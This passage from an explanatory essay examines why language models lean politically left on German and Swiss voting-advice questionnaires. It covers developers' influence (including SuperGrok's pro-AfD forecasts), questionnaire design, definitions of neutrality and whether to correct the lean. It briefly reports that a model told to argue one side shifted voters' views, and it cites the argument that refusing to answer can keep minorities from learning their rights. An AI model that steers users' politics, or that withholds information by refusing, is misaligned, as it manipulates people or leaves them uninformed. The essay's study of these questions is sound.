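Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 wrote the left-wing statements in a more careful, factual tone. Reward models also start out as base models, so they could inherit a lean from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues this for values in general. Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so their study doesn't show how much of the preference would carry over to a finished chatbot.

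### Developers' choices

Developers' own politics could influence their choice of training text, raters and rules for good answers. Buyl and colleagues compared how models describe political figures and found that models from Western companies wrote more favourably about people associated with peace, equality and minority rights than models from Arab countries did. American models responding in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models responding in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

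American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive values, whereas Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. This was an early version of Grok, and the models fell in a quite different order in the 2026 Wahl-O-Mat test.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that models reflect their creators' worldview, but they did not try to identify the causes. A Chinese company may tune its model to praise Chinese leaders, or it may just train it on more Chinese text. The finding is compatible with models showing no national difference on Smartvote, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to care what a model writes about Hong Kong and hardly any to care what it writes about Swiss social policy.

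DIW Berlin's comparison of five chatbots seems to show that a developer influences what its model writes about German politics. In *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, Fratzscher (2026) told the chatbots to act as economists at an independent institute. They had to assume that each of four possible governments would carry out its full programme, forecast the effects, and name the most effective government on 37 indicators for Germany and 25 for Saxony-Anhalt.

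In the paper's charts, SuperGrok named an AfD government on 24 of the 37 national indicators and 12 of the 25 for Saxony-Anhalt, although the text describes both shares as just under half. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot never named the AfD, and DeepSeek named it once, for reducing immigration.

Some of SuperGrok's 24 choices are hardly endorsements. The AfD promises lower company taxes and less immigration, so even a critic could call it the most effective party at achieving them. More strikingly, SuperGrok forecast that an AfD government would raise economic output by 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points compared with current policy, despite the trade barriers it predicted if Germany left the EU. The other four forecast losses. SuperGrok also cited mainly AfD documents, while the others cited mostly research institutes and international organisations.

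Fratzscher takes this as strong evidence that SuperGrok's makers deliberately distort information, and notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly endorsed the AfD. The forecasts could also result from the choice of sources without any such intent, for example if the chatbot searched for a party's plans and relied on the party's own claims. Because the test asked for forecasts, it doesn't show which AfD policies SuperGrok would agree with on Wahl-O-Mat.

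Fratzscher considers a bias in the other four chatbots unlikely because their forecasts are similar, and because a Chinese model such as DeepSeek would hardly favour Germany's democratic parties. But chatbots that learned from the same studies would make similar forecasts even if those studies were biased. The economic research the chatbots cite is a better reason to trust their forecasts than the similarity between them.

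xAI's models are good evidence that a developer can move a chatbot away from the usual lean, but not that other developers put the lean there on purpose. Meta, for one, announced in 2025 that it wanted to remove bias from its Llama models, after acknowledging that leading models had historically leaned left. Llama Maverick, a model from that generation, still gave answers that liberals approved of more than conservatives did when Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested it.

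### How much the questionnaire could explain

Part of the pattern could come from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their political content. On the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat, a respondent who agrees with every statement is 13 points closer to the Greens than to the AfD. If other editions are similar, this tendency could produce most of the 15-point gap that Batzner and colleagues found for Cohere's Command, but only about a third of GPT-4o's 37-point gap and about a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's 53-point gap in Saxony-Anhalt.

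The choice of statements also affects the result, because the lean varies by subject. In the American survey data of Aldahoul and colleagues, most models were to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between the two parties. A questionnaire with more statements about taxes and immigration and fewer about the climate would make the models look more moderate, though probably not right-wing.

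Wording can have the same effect within a single subject. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. An editor who used only one of these statements would record a different economic position depending on which one they picked.

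Still, the lean also appears in the measure by Faulborn and colleagues, which cancels out the tendency to agree with statements, and in surveys made independently of Wahl-O-Mat. The best-supported explanation is that the training text gives the models a weak lean and tuning makes it stronger and more consistent. The questionnaires then enlarge it by an amount that depends on the edition and the model. It is still unclear how much of the tuning effect comes from the raters' politics, the rules they follow or training for truthfulness.

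### What a neutral placement would be

Whatever causes the lean, calling it a bias requires a neutral point to measure from:

bias = model's position − neutral position.

Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because in statistics it means the distance between an estimate and the truth, and politics has no agreed neutral position to serve as the truth.

One possible standard for a model with no lean is equal agreement with every party. Answering "neutral" to every statement doesn't meet it, since in 2021 those answers scored 62% agreement with the FDP and the CDU/CSU but 50% with the SPD. A model could reach equal scores only if someone chose its answers to produce them, and those answers would need adjusting whenever a new party joined the comparison. Equal agreement also gives a party with 5% of the vote the same weight as one with 30%.

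The median voter is another possible reference point, and in American data it differs from the midpoint between the parties. On a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1, Aldahoul and colleagues put the median voter at about 0.30. A model at 0.5 would be equally far from both groups but to the right of most voters, while a model at the median would be closer to the Democrats. The median also depends on the electorate. In Saxony-Anhalt, where the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in 2026, the median voter is almost certainly to the right of Germany's.

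In Barmettler's Swiss study, GPT-5.4 was to the left of the average member of parliament but sided with the majority of voters on 47 of 48 ballot proposals. Whether it counts as biased or almost perfectly neutral therefore depends on whether it is compared with parliament or the popular vote. This is true even if the model was only recalling the results of those votes.

A model could also decline to answer, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, and that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning about their rights. They add that a moderate view is also a political position. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, such as presenting all reasonable views or labelling an answer as one-sided.

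Some of these approximations contradict each other. One requires a model to give every user the same answer, while another requires each user to have a model that shares their views. The models that moved towards a politician's party after the prompt "I am Friedrich Merz" fail the first and partly meet the second. Neutrality can also be approximated across the whole market, by letting users choose among models with different leanings. By that standard, Grok's lean makes the market more neutral.

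Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people on opposing sides judge an answer. They consider only answers that cannot please one side more without pleasing the other less, and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. In their test, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues. Answers with one paragraph for each side came closest to this standard most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased liberals more on average, while Grok's lean varied by issue.

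This definition doesn't require finding a political centre, but it measures approval rather than accuracy, and both sides might like a wrong answer. Like the developers' tests of even-handedness, it applies to written answers, so a chatbot could meet it without any change in its Wahl-O-Mat placement.

### Whether to correct the lean

Many researchers treat the lean as a fault. Hagendorff quotes some who warn of effects on elections, echo chambers and an "algorithmic monoculture". In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI. The best argument for correcting the lean is that reasonable people disagree about taxes and migration, and that a few companies should not tilt so many conversations the same way. This is a real concern because the models give similar answers to Smartvote's questions.

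The evidence that the lean changes users' minds is weaker. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters discussed a policy with a language model. A model told to argue for one side moved voters' views by more than 10 percentage points compared with an ordinary conversation. The researchers detected no effect from ordinary conversations.

Hagendorff argues that developers should not correct the lean because it follows from the aims of making models harmless and honest. Harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are mainly concerns of the left. Honesty means following the evidence, even when one side disputes it. The developers' rules leave out values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and tradition. Hagendorff concludes that removing the lean would mean giving equal weight to false or harmful positions.

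This is a plausible account of why the rules might favour one side, but "inevitable" goes too far. GPT-4 was close to the centre in the test by Faulborn and colleagues. A critic can also accept that the rules favour the left and conclude that developers should change them. Honesty alone can't settle most Wahl-O-Mat statements. Studies can estimate how much a higher tax on flights would reduce emissions, and a model should report that estimate whichever party it helps, but studies can't determine how much more a holiday should cost for the sake of the climate.

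Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their models learn from. They do not call for equal amounts of left and right text, since giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism. Buyl and colleagues also prefer openness about design choices to enforced neutrality, which a government could abuse, and suggest that regulators prevent a few models from dominating the market.
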